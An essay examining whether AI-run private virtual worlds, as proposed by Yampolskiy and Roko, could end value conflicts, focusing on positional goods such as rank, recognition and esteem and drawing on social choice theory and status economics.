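# Status, Recognition and Influence in a Future of Private Virtual Worlds

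## Private worlds as an answer to clashing values

A private world is a virtual world run to suit one person, its occupant, who could choose its climate, laws, history and inhabitants. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a sufficiently capable AI should one day give everyone such a world, because people who no longer share their surroundings no longer have to fight over how to run them. The proposal works most simply for desires about one's own life. But many desires are about other people, such as the desire to outrank them, win their esteem, change what they do, or hear them admit that one was right. How much conflict private worlds could end depends on what satisfying these desires requires from other minds, and on whether a private world can provide it.

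### Why merging values leaves someone out

Suppose three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cara, must decide what their town does on Sundays. Ann's first choice is a quiet day of worship, then a market, then a festival. Ben puts the market first, then the festival, then worship. Cara puts the festival first, then worship, then the market. Two of the three prefer worship to the market, two prefer the market to the festival, and two prefer the festival to worship. Whichever option the town chooses, a majority would prefer a specific alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

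In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can accept every possible combination of rankings and also meet three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, its ordering of any two options depends only on how people order those two, and no single person's ranking always prevails. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites the theorem as the formal reason why human preferences do not add up to one consistent goal for an AI to pursue. The theorem applies only to rankings, so a rule that also weighs how strongly people feel can escape it, provided someone can measure strength of feeling on a common scale. But even that rule picks one Sunday for the whole town, so somebody gets a Sunday they did not want.

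Developers of AI models already face a version of this problem. In a common training method, many people say which of two answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model towards the favoured ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the objective in such training to a hidden ballot box, because it combines conflicting judgments into a single pattern of behaviour and has known faults of voting, such as openness to manipulation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) surveys proofs that, under stated conditions, such training methods violate properties one would want in any fair way to combine preferences.

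Some rules avoid one fault but have another. Under a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one person, whose preference decides the outcome. Nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives this as a key example of a manipulation-proof rule. In the town, the lottery winner gets their first choice for Sunday, but one of the other two always gets their last choice.

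### Yampolskiy's individual simulated universes

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, divides the task of aligning AI with human values into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy assumes that someone will solve the first part, leaves the third aside, and considers the second probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. The paper proposes to avoid combining values by having a superintelligent AI run an "individual simulated universe" for each person. The AI would keep adjusting each universe to that person's values, meaning what the person would want after fuller knowledge and reflection. The journal version, *Metaverse*, makes the same proposal.

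People could live in such a universe as software copies of their minds, or they could stay in their biological bodies, tended by robots, while a simulation feeds their senses. Yampolskiy expects simulations to become so good that occupants could not tell by any test whether their surroundings were synthetic. He adds that it would probably be best if they forgot they were in a simulation, to spare them "solipsism syndrome", the sense that nothing outside one's own mind is real.

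A private world need not be comfortable or fair. Its occupant could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could ask for danger and competition that increase with their skill, as in a good video game. An undo button could reverse anything the occupant came to regret. For company, the paper suggests philosophical zombies, which behave exactly as conscious beings do but experience nothing, or non-player characters like those in video games.

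Yampolskiy allows people to play in one another's universes, perhaps as other characters, and to bring home values they discover there. Their own universes would then adapt to those values. Two or more people could also share a universe if they came to accept a set of values that satisfied them all. A shared universe would fit each person's wishes less closely, so Yampolskiy insists on a "divorce" option.

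Yampolskiy put the idea more plainly in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). People who disagree about room temperature can each have their own universe and invite the other to visit. Two religions that claim the same indivisible holy site can each have a virtual version of it. The AI still has to satisfy each person, but that is much easier than satisfying everyone at once: "We don't have to get 8 billion humans to agree on anything."

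The 2019 paper acknowledges several unsolved problems. People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world that houses the computers. A superintelligence must still run that physical world and allocate its resources. Nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect people's well-being, even if they could not tell it from a real one, and any measure of an occupant's satisfaction would be hard to design and easy to abuse. The paper also claims that its scheme is better for everyone except people who want others to do badly.

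The proposal also depends on an AI that does what its designers intend, and Yampolskiy no longer expects people to be able to control a superintelligent one. Yampolskiy told the host of another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), that it took almost a decade to reach this conclusion. The question is therefore whether separate worlds would settle people's conflicts if people did have such an AI.

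### Two relatives: the archipelago and ELYSIUM

People with clashing values could also avoid conflict by living apart in the physical world. The essayist Scott Alexander imagined such an arrangement in a blog post reprinted as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Alexander starts from a weakness in the liberal rule that people may do as they like if they harm nobody. Defining harm as only violence and theft ignores how advertising, media and custom shape everyone's life. But if those influences count as harm, every group can describe its rivals' way of life as harmful, and the struggle to control other people resumes.

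In the thought experiment, a wizard hands out a map to an undiscovered chain of empty islands, and any group of like-minded people can settle one under its own charter. Religious conservatives can ban what they consider vice, libertarians can abolish regulation, and dieters can keep doughnuts out of sight. A limited central government stops the islands from making war or polluting one another, and lets each community decide how much outside information to let in. Its most important duty is to protect the right to leave. Anyone may leave any community free of charge, and every child takes a class about the other communities and how to reach them. Alexander notes that the philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed something similar as a libertarian utopia.

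An archipelago community differs from a private world because its members are real people who chose it and can leave. Alexander doubted that the scheme was practical, partly because there is no empty frontier and partly because people rarely move for political reasons, even when moving is easy, as it is between American states. Simulation would remove the first obstacle by creating new places to live. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy to support trillions of simulated universes.

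*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), by a pseudonymous writer, combines the two ideas. AI systems would work out what each person would want on reflection and give each a separate utopia based on it. People could pool their resources and live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, including bans on unwanted torture and on using one's utopia as a weapon. Thomas Cederborg, who criticises the plan at length in the comments, says its rules also require any newly created mind to consent enthusiastically to its own creation. Roko adds further protections in the comments, including a "cosmic block" that would let people prevent other utopias from knowing about them, and a scheme for paying to cancel computations in someone else's world.

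### The assumption the proposals share

Yampolskiy, Alexander and Roko all expect separation to remove most conflict because they assume that most of what people want concerns their own surroundings. Roko comes close to stating this when describing the point of ELYSIUM as giving people control over "non-overlapping places". Roko grants that some people have preferences about the whole universe, but considers these less important than the direct wish to have a place of one's own.

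Formally, the assumption is that person *i*'s satisfaction depends only on *x*ᵢ, which stands for everything that happens in *i*'s own world. An AI can then find the best *x*ᵢ for each person separately. Ann gets her day of worship, Ben his market and Cara her festival, and their choices restrict each other only because all the worlds share a limited amount of computing capacity. People still have to negotiate over territory, meaning room to live by their own rules, whether that room is land or computing capacity. Roko likewise expects most human conflict to turn into a much easier negotiation over who gets how much money or general-purpose resources.

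### Desires that depend on other minds

A relational desire is one whose satisfaction depends on other minds as well as on one's own experience. In the notation above, person *i*'s satisfaction depends on both *x*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ, the state of another person *j*'s mind. If *j* also has a private world, that world is meant to suit *j*'s life, which includes *m*ⱼ, so the two people's wishes can still conflict even though they share no surroundings.

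Ann's vote for a day of worship could express either sort of desire. She may want silence and a service to attend, or she may want Ben, who has never believed, to share her faith. The second is a desire to convert, which is about a change in Ben's beliefs.

Other relational desires are just as ordinary. A swimmer who wants to be the best in her county wants rank, and whether she gets it depends on how well everyone else there swims. A man whose colleagues have never listened to him wants recognition as their equal. A retired teacher who hopes that her former pupils live differently because of her lessons wants influence. A geologist whose theory the profession laughed at wants her critics to concede that she was right.

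Recognition and esteem are easy to confuse. Someone is recognised when another mind treats them as someone who counts, whether as an equal person or for particular merits. Esteem is a favourable judgment of someone's qualities or performance, and it comes in degrees. A judge may think poorly of a defendant's character and still recognise the defendant as a person with rights.

Any of these desires can go unsatisfied without the person noticing. If the geologist's critics are only humouring her, she feels vindicated but hasn't been. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Yampolskiy asks what difference it makes whether something is real if nobody can tell. For a relational desire, the difference is, by definition, whether the person gets what they wanted or only believes they did. This leaves open how far people's actual wishes for status and acknowledgement are relational, and how far people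 would settle for the feeling.

A mind is independent if neither the occupant nor anyone acting for the occupant has set its judgments or its choice to stay. An independent mind can still be influenced, since a pupil persuaded by a teacher still judges for herself, and it need not be human. A designed admirer is an inhabitant of a private world, conscious or not, whose maker built it to esteem the occupant. An occupant might also order rivals, critics or indifferent strangers, but their opinions would still be designed.

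### Three kinds of private world

The simplest private world contains no other minds and nothing that seems to be one. Roko imagines a man alone in a volcano lair, playing video games. He can have any landscape and any pastime, but nobody is there to look up to him or disagree with him.

A private world with unconscious characters may hold crowds, courts, congregations and old friends, all of whom talk and act as people do but experience nothing. Yampolskiy sketches such a world, with zombies and game characters. An occupant who had forgotten entering it would take the characters for people.

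In the remaining kind of world, the inhabitants are conscious and designed for the occupant. One commenter on the ELYSIUM post thought that hardly anyone would spend long with ordinary humans once they could have people "made bespoke for them". Roko expects that most humans, given the resources, would fill a personal utopia with other humans and put themselves at the top of a status hierarchy. Such inhabitants can be happy or miserable, so their makers owe them something. Roko calls being forced to live below the top of someone else's hierarchy a kind of "generalized consensual harm", but points out that a ban on creating these inhabitants would deprive them of lives they might have enjoyed. Roko finds no clear boundary and relies on informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of an inhabitant's existence is miserable.

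Real people can enter any of these worlds as guests or cohabitants, under the arrangements Yampolskiy describes for visiting and sharing. Ann could invite Ben to her Sunday service. Ben would be an independent mind, because he could decline the invitation, have his own opinion of the service, and go home when he liked.

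## Why rank cannot be produced in larger quantity

A private world could give its occupant a beach or a palace without taking anything from others except some computing capacity. Rank is harder to supply because when a swimmer rises from third place to second, somebody else drops to third, and no advance in wealth or technology creates another first place. Rank is the clearest example of a positional good, a good whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

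### Natural scarcity, crowding and rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. Growth brings food, clothing and cars to more and more people, but it does little to increase the supply of unspoilt views or leadership jobs. Such goods go to whoever is ahead of others in income or qualifications, however rich the society becomes. Hirsch never defined the term precisely, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition. Positional goods are scarce goods whose supply cannot be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

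Hirsch's examples are scarce for different reasons. Nature and history limit the supply of coastline and of paintings by old masters. Crowding spoils other goods, such as a remote village that tourists love because few of them have found it. Others, such as status symbols, please their owners because most people lack them, so making more of them removes their appeal.

Competition for any of these goods tends to be wasteful. Drissen's *A Losing Game* quotes Hirsch's image of a crowd: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." If more people earn degrees while the number of leadership jobs stays the same, employers can ask for more years of education, and candidates spend longer competing for the same posts.

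Later writers shifted attention from supply to comparison. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. In 2006, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift proposed the definition that most philosophers now use, which is that a good is positional if its absolute value to its holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of that good. Their main example is education. A degree is worth less in the job market once everyone has one, even though its holder knows as much as before. Even health is partly positional by this definition, because healthier people have an advantage in competing for jobs.

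Hirsch would call a beach house positional because nobody can make more coastline, even if its owner never thinks about the neighbours. Under Brighouse and Swift's definition, it is positional only to the extent that its value to the owner depends on how many other people have one.

Private worlds would relieve much of the scarcity Hirsch described. Everyone could have a coastline and an undiscovered village. A degree would lose its competitive value, but nobody would need one to get a job. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt would satisfy someone who loves the picture, but not someone who wants the canvas he touched. High rank is different because a person can hold it only in relation to other people.

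### Pagano's negative shares

The economist Ugo Pagano argued in 1999 that only goods such as status and power should be called "positional", and defined them formally. Pagano's *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development* restates the definition, which is based on how much of a unit of a good one person consumes when another person consumes that unit.

- If the good is private, like a loaf of bread, the other person consumes 0. People have to divide such goods among themselves.
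- If it is purely public, like the light from a lighthouse, the other person also consumes 1.
- If it is purely positional, the other person consumes −1. A football team cannot be three points ahead unless another team is three points behind.

In a group of two, the shares of a purely positional good therefore add up to zero. One way to extend this to a larger group is to compare its members in pairs. Suppose five swimmers race, and in each pair the faster one gets +1 and the slower one −1.

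| Rank | Swimmers beaten | Swimmers ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The shares still add up to zero. If better training makes all five swimmers twice as fast, every share stays the same. If they all tie, each has a share of zero. Pagano also describes a "pan-positional" good, in which one person's gain counts in full against each of the others. If the winner gained one unit, each of the other four would lose one, and the total would be −3.

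With only one swimmer there are no pairs, so the only possible share is zero. Pagano's example is Robinson Crusoe, who can eat and keep warm on his island but cannot have status or power until Friday arrives. Likewise, learning to swim faster cannot give Roko's man in the volcano lair any status while he is alone.

Pagano also explains why people put too much effort into positional goods. Producing more of a good is worthwhile as long as people value an extra unit at more than it costs. For a public good, one adds up its value to everybody who enjoys it. For a purely positional good, one has to subtract the losses of the people it pushes down, so the efficient amount satisfies

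MRSᵢ − Σₕ MRSₕ = MRT

where MRSᵢ is the quantity of ordinary goods that person *i* would give up for one more unit, Σₕ MRSₕ is the total that the others would give up to avoid the matching loss, and MRT is the quantity of ordinary goods that society must forgo to produce the unit. Suppose one swimmer would give up ten days of holiday to overtake a rival, and the rival would give up ten days to stay ahead. The value of overtaking, for the two of them together, is zero, so any training they do only to beat each other is wasted. Each still has a reason to train, because neither has to count the other's loss.

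The same problem could upset the negotiation over computing capacity that Roko expects to be easy. If the owners of private worlds want more capacity than their neighbours have, no division can satisfy everyone.

### The dilemma for designed inhabitants

Adding people to a group can improve the position of those already in it. If a sixth swimmer joins and comes last, each of the original five gains a point and the newcomer gets −5. A private world could add such newcomers without limit, giving its occupant a county of slower swimmers or an empire of subjects.

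Pagano's definition creates a dilemma for this plan, though he does not discuss virtual worlds. If the designed inhabitants belong to the occupant's reference group, the people with whom the occupant compares themselves, they hold the negative shares that match the occupant's positive one. The private world has then moved the losing places to new inhabitants without reducing the number of losing places. If the inhabitants do not belong to the reference group, the occupant has a share of zero, like Robinson before Friday came.

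Unconscious characters fit most naturally on the second side. A swimmer may enjoy finishing ahead of four game characters, just as a runner may enjoy beating a pace set by a machine. But if the swimmer wants to be the best in her county, the race does not change her rank there.

Conscious inhabitants are harder to dismiss, and a low rank need not hurt them. Drissen argues that even if rank is zero-sum, its value to people almost never is. In her example, Ana and Ben compete to lead a political party. If Ana has wanted the job all her life and Ben is lukewarm, her victory helps her more than it hurts him. Drissen calls such contests "win-lose", meaning that one person gains at another's expense but the gain and the loss can differ in size. A designer could use this by filling the lower ranks with inhabitants who are content to be there.

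Creating rivals who do not mind losing would answer the complaint that somebody must suffer for the occupant's success, but it might also spoil the success. For many people, beating such rivals is a smaller achievement than beating opponents who badly want to win. A designer could make the rivals care more, but losing would then hurt them more. Their losses would also be planned, which makes creating them harder to justify than holding an ordinary race that anyone may win.

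### How much people care about rank

The dilemma would affect only a few occupants if few people cared about rank. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that asked students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In another, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half of the respondents chose the first world, giving up half their possible income to be ahead of others.

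The answers depended heavily on which good was being compared. The economist Robin Hanson quotes findings from this survey and later ones in the blog post *Mea Culpa*. In 1998, people cared most about being ahead in goods such as physical attractiveness and intelligence, and least about being ahead in holiday time. In a 2005 study, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the least positional concerns. People also cared more about their relative share of good things, such as restaurant meals, than of bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work.

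Imaginary choices may be a poor guide to what people feel in real life. Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, took survey answers from about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94, and matched them to estimates of average earnings in their local areas, which had about 150,000 inhabitants on average. In the simplest analysis, doubling a household's own income went with a rise in happiness of about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, and doubling average local earnings went with a fall of the same size.

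Richer areas might differ in other ways that make people unhappy, so Luttmer tested other explanations. The effect remained when he compared people within the same state at the same time, and it shrank but did not disappear when he allowed for higher local prices. When he followed the same individuals over time, the estimate was similar in size but less certain. Among people who had not moved, it was too imprecise to support a conclusion. The analysis that measured people's own income most carefully suggested that people would still be somewhat happier if everyone's income rose by the same percentage, so absolute wealth seems to matter too.

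The effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours, and it came almost entirely from neighbours with a similar level of education. This gives some support to the proposal of private worlds, because people who never meet richer neighbours may mind them less. Separation could therefore relieve the distress of having a lower rank, even though it cannot give everyone a high one.

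An experiment at the University of California supports the same conclusion. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a randomly chosen group of employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay, and later surveyed both these employees and others. Among those told, people who earned less than the median for their department and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to look for new ones. Those above the median became no more satisfied. The message made it easier for people to learn where they stood, without changing anyone's pay or rank. If the same asymmetry holds elsewhere, hiding comparisons would spare people at the bottom a good deal of dissatisfaction without making those at the top much less satisfied, but it would not help someone who wants to be at the top and to know it.

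### Rank, or what rank buys

These studies do not show how much people want rank for its own sake. High rank brings other benefits, several of which people could get in a private world without ranking high.

The survey told respondents to assume equal prices, but some who preferred $50,000 among people earning $25,000 may still have reasoned that the best houses and school places go to the highest bidders. If so, they wanted a higher relative income only as a means of getting the house. Tyssedal takes from Hirsch the point that goods in fixed supply are enough to cause wasteful competition, even among people who don't care about status. A private world could supply the house, and the desire to be richer than the neighbours might fade there.

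*A world without work?*, an article in *Economics and Philosophy*, cites the philosopher Joseph Heath's argument that people of high status get better treatment, which improves every part of their lives. A private world could easily provide polite waiters and attentive doctors, but that leaves open whether it could provide the regard that politeness usually expresses.

The pay experiment is similarly ambiguous. An employee who discovers that colleagues earn more may resent ranking lower, but may also conclude that the employer is unfair or that a better-paid job is available elsewhere.

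*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the idea that other people's higher incomes make everyone else worse off. It argues that survey answers about rank depend on how the questions are set up and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Everyday behaviour partly supports this objection. People often apply to universities and firms where most others will outrank them, which would be strange if they cared most about local rank.

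Comparison can hurt even when it has no material consequences. In *Relative Income and Happiness*, Ifcher, Zarghamee and colleagues (2018) gave participants in an online experiment points, some worth money and some worthless, and showed them how many another participant had received. People were happier to receive the points that were worth money, but they disliked having fewer points than the other person just as much when the points were worthless. Since worthless points buy nothing, at least part of the discomfort must come from the comparison itself. The experiment measured a passing feeling about small stakes, so it is weak evidence about lifelong ambitions.

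Some of what looks like a desire for rank is therefore a desire for things a private world could provide, and some of the distress of low rank would probably ease if people stopped seeing who was ahead. The wish to stand above other people would remain, but none of these studies measures how strong it would be if rank brought no other benefits.

### Rank after material abundance

Hirsch expected competition for positional goods to grow as material needs became easier to meet. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) makes the same prediction and warns that if status competitions overrun rich societies, those societies may be less peaceful in the long run than many people assume. It also models how the supply of positional goods responds to their prices, which matters if people can invent new contests when old ones become too expensive.

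*Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare* (Bosworth and Snower, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which abundance can make people worse off. Technology makes goods cheaper to produce, including goods that people buy for status, but it can do little to shorten the time that friendship and care require. People therefore spend more effort on goods, narrow their circle of close relationships, and compare themselves more with everyone outside it. Once status goods exceed a certain share of production, further technological progress reduces total welfare. A rough calibration for the United Kingdom suggested that this could happen in practice. The result depends on the assumption that people compete with those outside their circle. If separation also ended those comparisons, private worlds would avoid part of the damage, though they might leave people with fewer friends.

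*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a far more extreme kind of abundance, a "solved world" in which nobody needs human work for any practical purpose and people can reshape human nature. According to Readsome's summary of the book, relative standing is one reason some people might still work at an earlier stage of abundance, because a neighbour's bigger yacht makes one's own feel smaller. In the solved world, people could also remove their desire for rank, which would end the competition without giving anyone the rank they originally wanted.

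*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that Bostrom discusses positional goods but underestimates them. In a "plastic" world, people can have almost anything they want at once. Schwitzgebel names two important exceptions, positional goods and control over other people, and thinks they are enough to keep the world far from solved in a wide range of circumstances. He also argues that once some AI systems can copy themselves and pass on their traits, the lineages that reproduce fastest will spread until they reach the limits of the available energy and space. Even beings with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete for resources.

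An authority that limited reproduction could in principle prevent the natural scarcity described in the evolutionary argument, although Schwitzgebel expects futures without evolutionary competition to be unstable. First places would remain scarce under any authority, even with unlimited energy.

Contests might survive in such a world but lose much of their appeal. Scott Alexander, in his review of *Deep Utopia*, doubts Bostrom's suggestion that sport would remain a source of meaning. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict every weightlifter's results years in advance. If athletes had robot bodies, whoever could afford the best body would win. Someone would still come first, but more because of wealth or clever use of the rules than anything we now call talent.

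According to *A world without work?*, if people had a machine that could make anything for free, expensive trainers would no longer impress anyone, because everybody could have a perfect copy. The article predicts that people would instead use goods and services that contain human labour as status symbols, because each person has only 24 hours a day. Handmade furniture already sells for more than machine-made furniture that does the same job, and a British shirtmaker offers embroidered initials on shirts that are not handmade.

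The article also raises the possibility that the machine could copy human beings. A private world with conscious inhabitants would have much the same effect, since its occupant could order a thousand craftsmen as easily as a thousand chairs. The craftsmen's time would then be as abundant as the chairs, and having it would not impress anyone whose own world could provide the same. The time of a particular person outside, who might have preferred to spend it on something else, would still be scarce.

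## Whether everyone can rank first at something

In the race among five swimmers, rank is zero-sum because all five care about the same result. A chess player who has never learned to swim loses nothing when one of them wins. Each contest has only one first place, but there can be many contests, so perhaps everyone could find one that they care about and can win.

### Friedman's many ladders

The economist David Friedman, in *The Economics of Status*, traces this idea to his student days at Harvard, which he calls a perfect social system because it had "Everyone at the top of his own ladder". Students who put on plays saw everyone else as their audience, and students who ran political clubs saw everyone else as voters to herd into meetings. Friedman admits that he exaggerates, and that some students no doubt put themselves at the bottom. He argues that people care about their status as they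 perceive it, so two people can each rank above the other by their own standards.

In *Virtual Status*, Friedman imagines Eugene, a chess master, and Charles, a billionaire. Winning a tournament raises Eugene's status without lowering that of Charles, who does not care about chess. Friedman also mentions game characters who praise every player as a hero, but Eugene does not need them because real chess players admire him.

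People also choose which rankings to care about. A nurse with a modest position at a hospital may be a king in a club that re-creates medieval life, and this doesn't lower the doctors' status. Friedman, in *Subjective Status or Fooling Our Genes*, adds that most people belong to several circles and judge themselves mainly by the ones where they rank high. He concludes that a society should avoid any single ranking that everyone accepts. If one did emerge, people would soon form smaller groups with their own rankings.

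Multiplying first places in this way requires several groups that disagree about what is worth doing well, but it does not require private worlds.

### Nozick on envy and self-esteem

The philosopher Robert Nozick was less optimistic. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he distinguishes several attitudes to other people's advantages by asking how someone would rank four possibilities: both people have a thing, only the other person has it, only oneself has it, or neither has it. People with any of the three attitudes below would rather be the only one who has the thing than have neither person have it, but they differ in a second preference.

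| Attitude | Second preference |
|---|---|
| Envious | Would rather neither had it than only the other person |
| Competitive | Is indifferent between both having it and neither having it |
| Spiteful | Would rather neither had it than both |

Suppose private worlds give everybody a large garden. The envious person can no longer complain that only someone else has one. The competitive person is no better off than if gardens did not exist, and the spiteful person is worse off.

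Nozick explains envy by how people judge themselves. In his example, a man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else there can sink only one. He and his neighbours think he is very good. Then Jerry West, a professional basketball star, arrives. The man shoots as well as before but no longer thinks he is good, because his only standard was what other people could do.

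For the same reason, people would not become proud if everyone improved. Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. Nozick argues that someone at that level would then be average and would feel no special worth, because people base self-esteem on what distinguishes them from others. Similarly, people today take no pride in having thumbs or being able to speak.

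In Nozick's model, each person has a score on every dimension that people value, such as wealth, looks or athletic skill. People weight the dimensions differently, so everyone might rank near the top by their own weighting. But if a society made everybody equally rich, people might compare themselves on looks or intelligence instead. Nozick suggests that some natural assumptions could even lead to a "principle of the conservation of envy", though he does not state the assumptions or derive the principle. He also worries that envy could worsen if there were fewer dimensions, because more people would then do badly on all of them.

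He allows an exception for wisdom and enlightenment. It makes sense to want to be as wise or enlightened as possible, but it would be bizarre to want above all to be more enlightened than anyone else. People who judge themselves by how wise or enlightened they are do not need to rank first.

Private worlds could make it both harder and easier for everyone to rank first at something. They would abolish differences in wealth, which are now some people's main source of pride, but they would also give people the time and equipment to take up thousands of new pursuits. Nozick recommends this kind of variety, with no common view of how much each pursuit matters. He doubts that any central programme could create it, because if everyone supported the programme, people would start to rank one another by how much they had contributed to it.

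### Three people who each come first

The three neighbours who could not agree about Sundays can illustrate how different weightings work. Suppose Ann is the best singer, Ben the best chess player and Cara the best cook. Each gives 60% of the weight to their own best activity and 20% to each of the other two. The last three columns show everyone's overall score under each person's weighting.

| | Singing | Chess | Cooking | By Ann's weighting | By Ben's weighting | By Cara's weighting |
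|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 | 5 | **7.2** | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | **6.6** | 4.2 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.4 | 6.0 | **7.6** |

Ann's score by her own weighting, for example, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2. Each of the three comes first by their own weighting. If the town agreed to weight the activities equally, Cara would come first with 6.7, Ann second with 6.0 and Ben last with 5.0. If the town valued only singing, Ben would be last and could not improve his position by changing his own weights.

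Different weightings do not help everyone. A fourth neighbour who scored 2 in every activity would come last in all three columns, and would need to find another activity to be proud of.

In the table, Ben comes first by his own weighting but last by Ann's and Cara's. That may be enough if he only wants to think well of himself. To win esteem from others, he needs people who care about chess as much as he does, and some of them may play better than him.

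### Whether smaller groups create more status

*Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), by the economist Robert Frank, takes its title from the choice between being a big fish in a small pond and a small fish in a big one. *Fragmented status doesn’t help*, a blog post replying to Friedman, argues that dividing people among more ponds doesn't necessarily create more status, because one person can rise within a pond only if another falls. More ponds could still leave people better off, depending on how they measure their position.

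Suppose 100 people compete in one group and then split into ten groups of ten. The number of first places rises from one to ten. The average number of people ranked above each person falls from 49.5 to 4.5, so people gain on average if they care about how many others are above them. The average number ranked below each person falls by the same amount, so they lose on average if they care about how many are below them. If they care about the proportion of their rivals whom they outrank, the average stays at one half. In groups of one, everybody comes first but has no rivals to outrank.

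According to the post, people probably care about all of these to some extent. The baker of the best rhubarb pie at a state fair may be proud of it for years, but she probably does not feel as important as the president. Ranking first in a larger group is worth more, and dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer large groups to rank first in.

### Paying people to rank lower

Frank asks in his book why anyone would stay in the lower half of a group. Half the positions in any firm must be in its bottom half, as a passage quoted in *It’s not just about status* points out, so some workers can enjoy high rank only if others accept low rank. Frank argues that the firm compensates low-ranked workers by paying its least productive workers somewhat more than their output is worth and its most productive workers somewhat less. Henderson, in *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, describes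 the difference as an implicit tax on high rank. The top workers could earn more elsewhere, but they would lose their position.

People differ in how much they would pay for rank, so such an arrangement can benefit both sides. Frank (1984), in *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure*, concludes that sorting workers among firms by their willingness to pay for rank makes some better off and none worse off than if every firm paid workers exactly what they produced. Gola (2024), in *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns*, develops the idea in a model of two-person teams. A simplified version sets each worker's satisfaction at

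own wage + *s* × (own wage − co-worker's wage)

where *s* measures how much the worker cares about earning more than the co-worker. Suppose Olga produces goods worth 100 a day and Paul produces goods worth 60, whoever they work with. If each worked with someone equally productive, Olga would earn 100 and Paul 60, with no difference in pay to please or annoy either of them.

If they work together and Olga gives Paul 7 of her earnings, she receives 93 and he receives 67. Suppose Olga cares a lot about the difference (*s* = 0.5) and Paul cares little (*s* = 0.125). Olga's satisfaction is 93 + 0.5 × 26 = 106, and Paul's is 67 − 0.125 × 26 = 63.75, so both do better than before. If Paul cared as much as Olga, he would need a payment of at least 10 to accept the lower place, and Olga would gain nothing by paying it.

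In Gola's model, when output does not depend on who works with whom, the most skilled workers end up with the co-workers who care least about relative pay, as Frank had conjectured. When technology makes skilled workers more productive, some of the gain can reach less skilled workers, but only those who do not much mind earning less than a colleague. Real pay scales are limited evidence for the theory, because employers may also keep salaries close together to encourage teamwork or because they cannot measure each person's output.

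In *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, Friedman accepts that people care about relative income but argues that they compare themselves mainly with those near them. Most American voters in the 1960s were not poor, so they would have had reason to oppose President Johnson's promise to end poverty if they had wanted to stay ahead of strangers. Friedman notes that they did not oppose it. The smaller the groups within which people compare themselves, the more people can rank first.

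Money would be a poor way to compensate people who already had everything it could buy, but they could still agree to take lower positions in each other's groups. Paul might accept a minor role in Olga's theatre company if she agreed to sing in the back row of his choir. Such exchanges would let many people come first at something, as long as each was willing to come lower at something else and to spend time in other people's audiences.

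### Being valued without being first

The philosopher John Rawls thought people could respect themselves without ranking first. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes self-respect as the conviction that one's aims are worth pursuing, together with confidence in one's ability to pursue them. Both are hard to sustain alone. People need activities that make good use of their abilities, and they need others they esteem to appreciate what they do.

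Rawls thinks one community of shared interests is normally enough to support a person's self-respect. The community's absolute level of achievement does not matter, so a village choir can support its singers' self-respect as well as a famous opera company can. Each singer can also appreciate all the others, so one person's self-respect does not reduce another's. *Rawlsian Self-Respect* (2012) sets out the objection that Rawls's political principles may not be enough to secure self-respect. Equal liberties might help people see that they have equal standing as citizens without convincing them that their own aims are valuable. If the objection is right, equal rights to a private world would not guarantee self-respect, and people would still need a community such as a choir.

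Respect from the people around us seems to matter more for well-being than wealth does. In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011), Anderson, Kraus and colleagues studied 80 members of 12 student groups, including sororities and military training groups. They measured each student's standing by fellow members' ratings, the student's own rating and the number of leadership posts held. Standing predicted well-being with a standardised coefficient of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for family income relative to the group.

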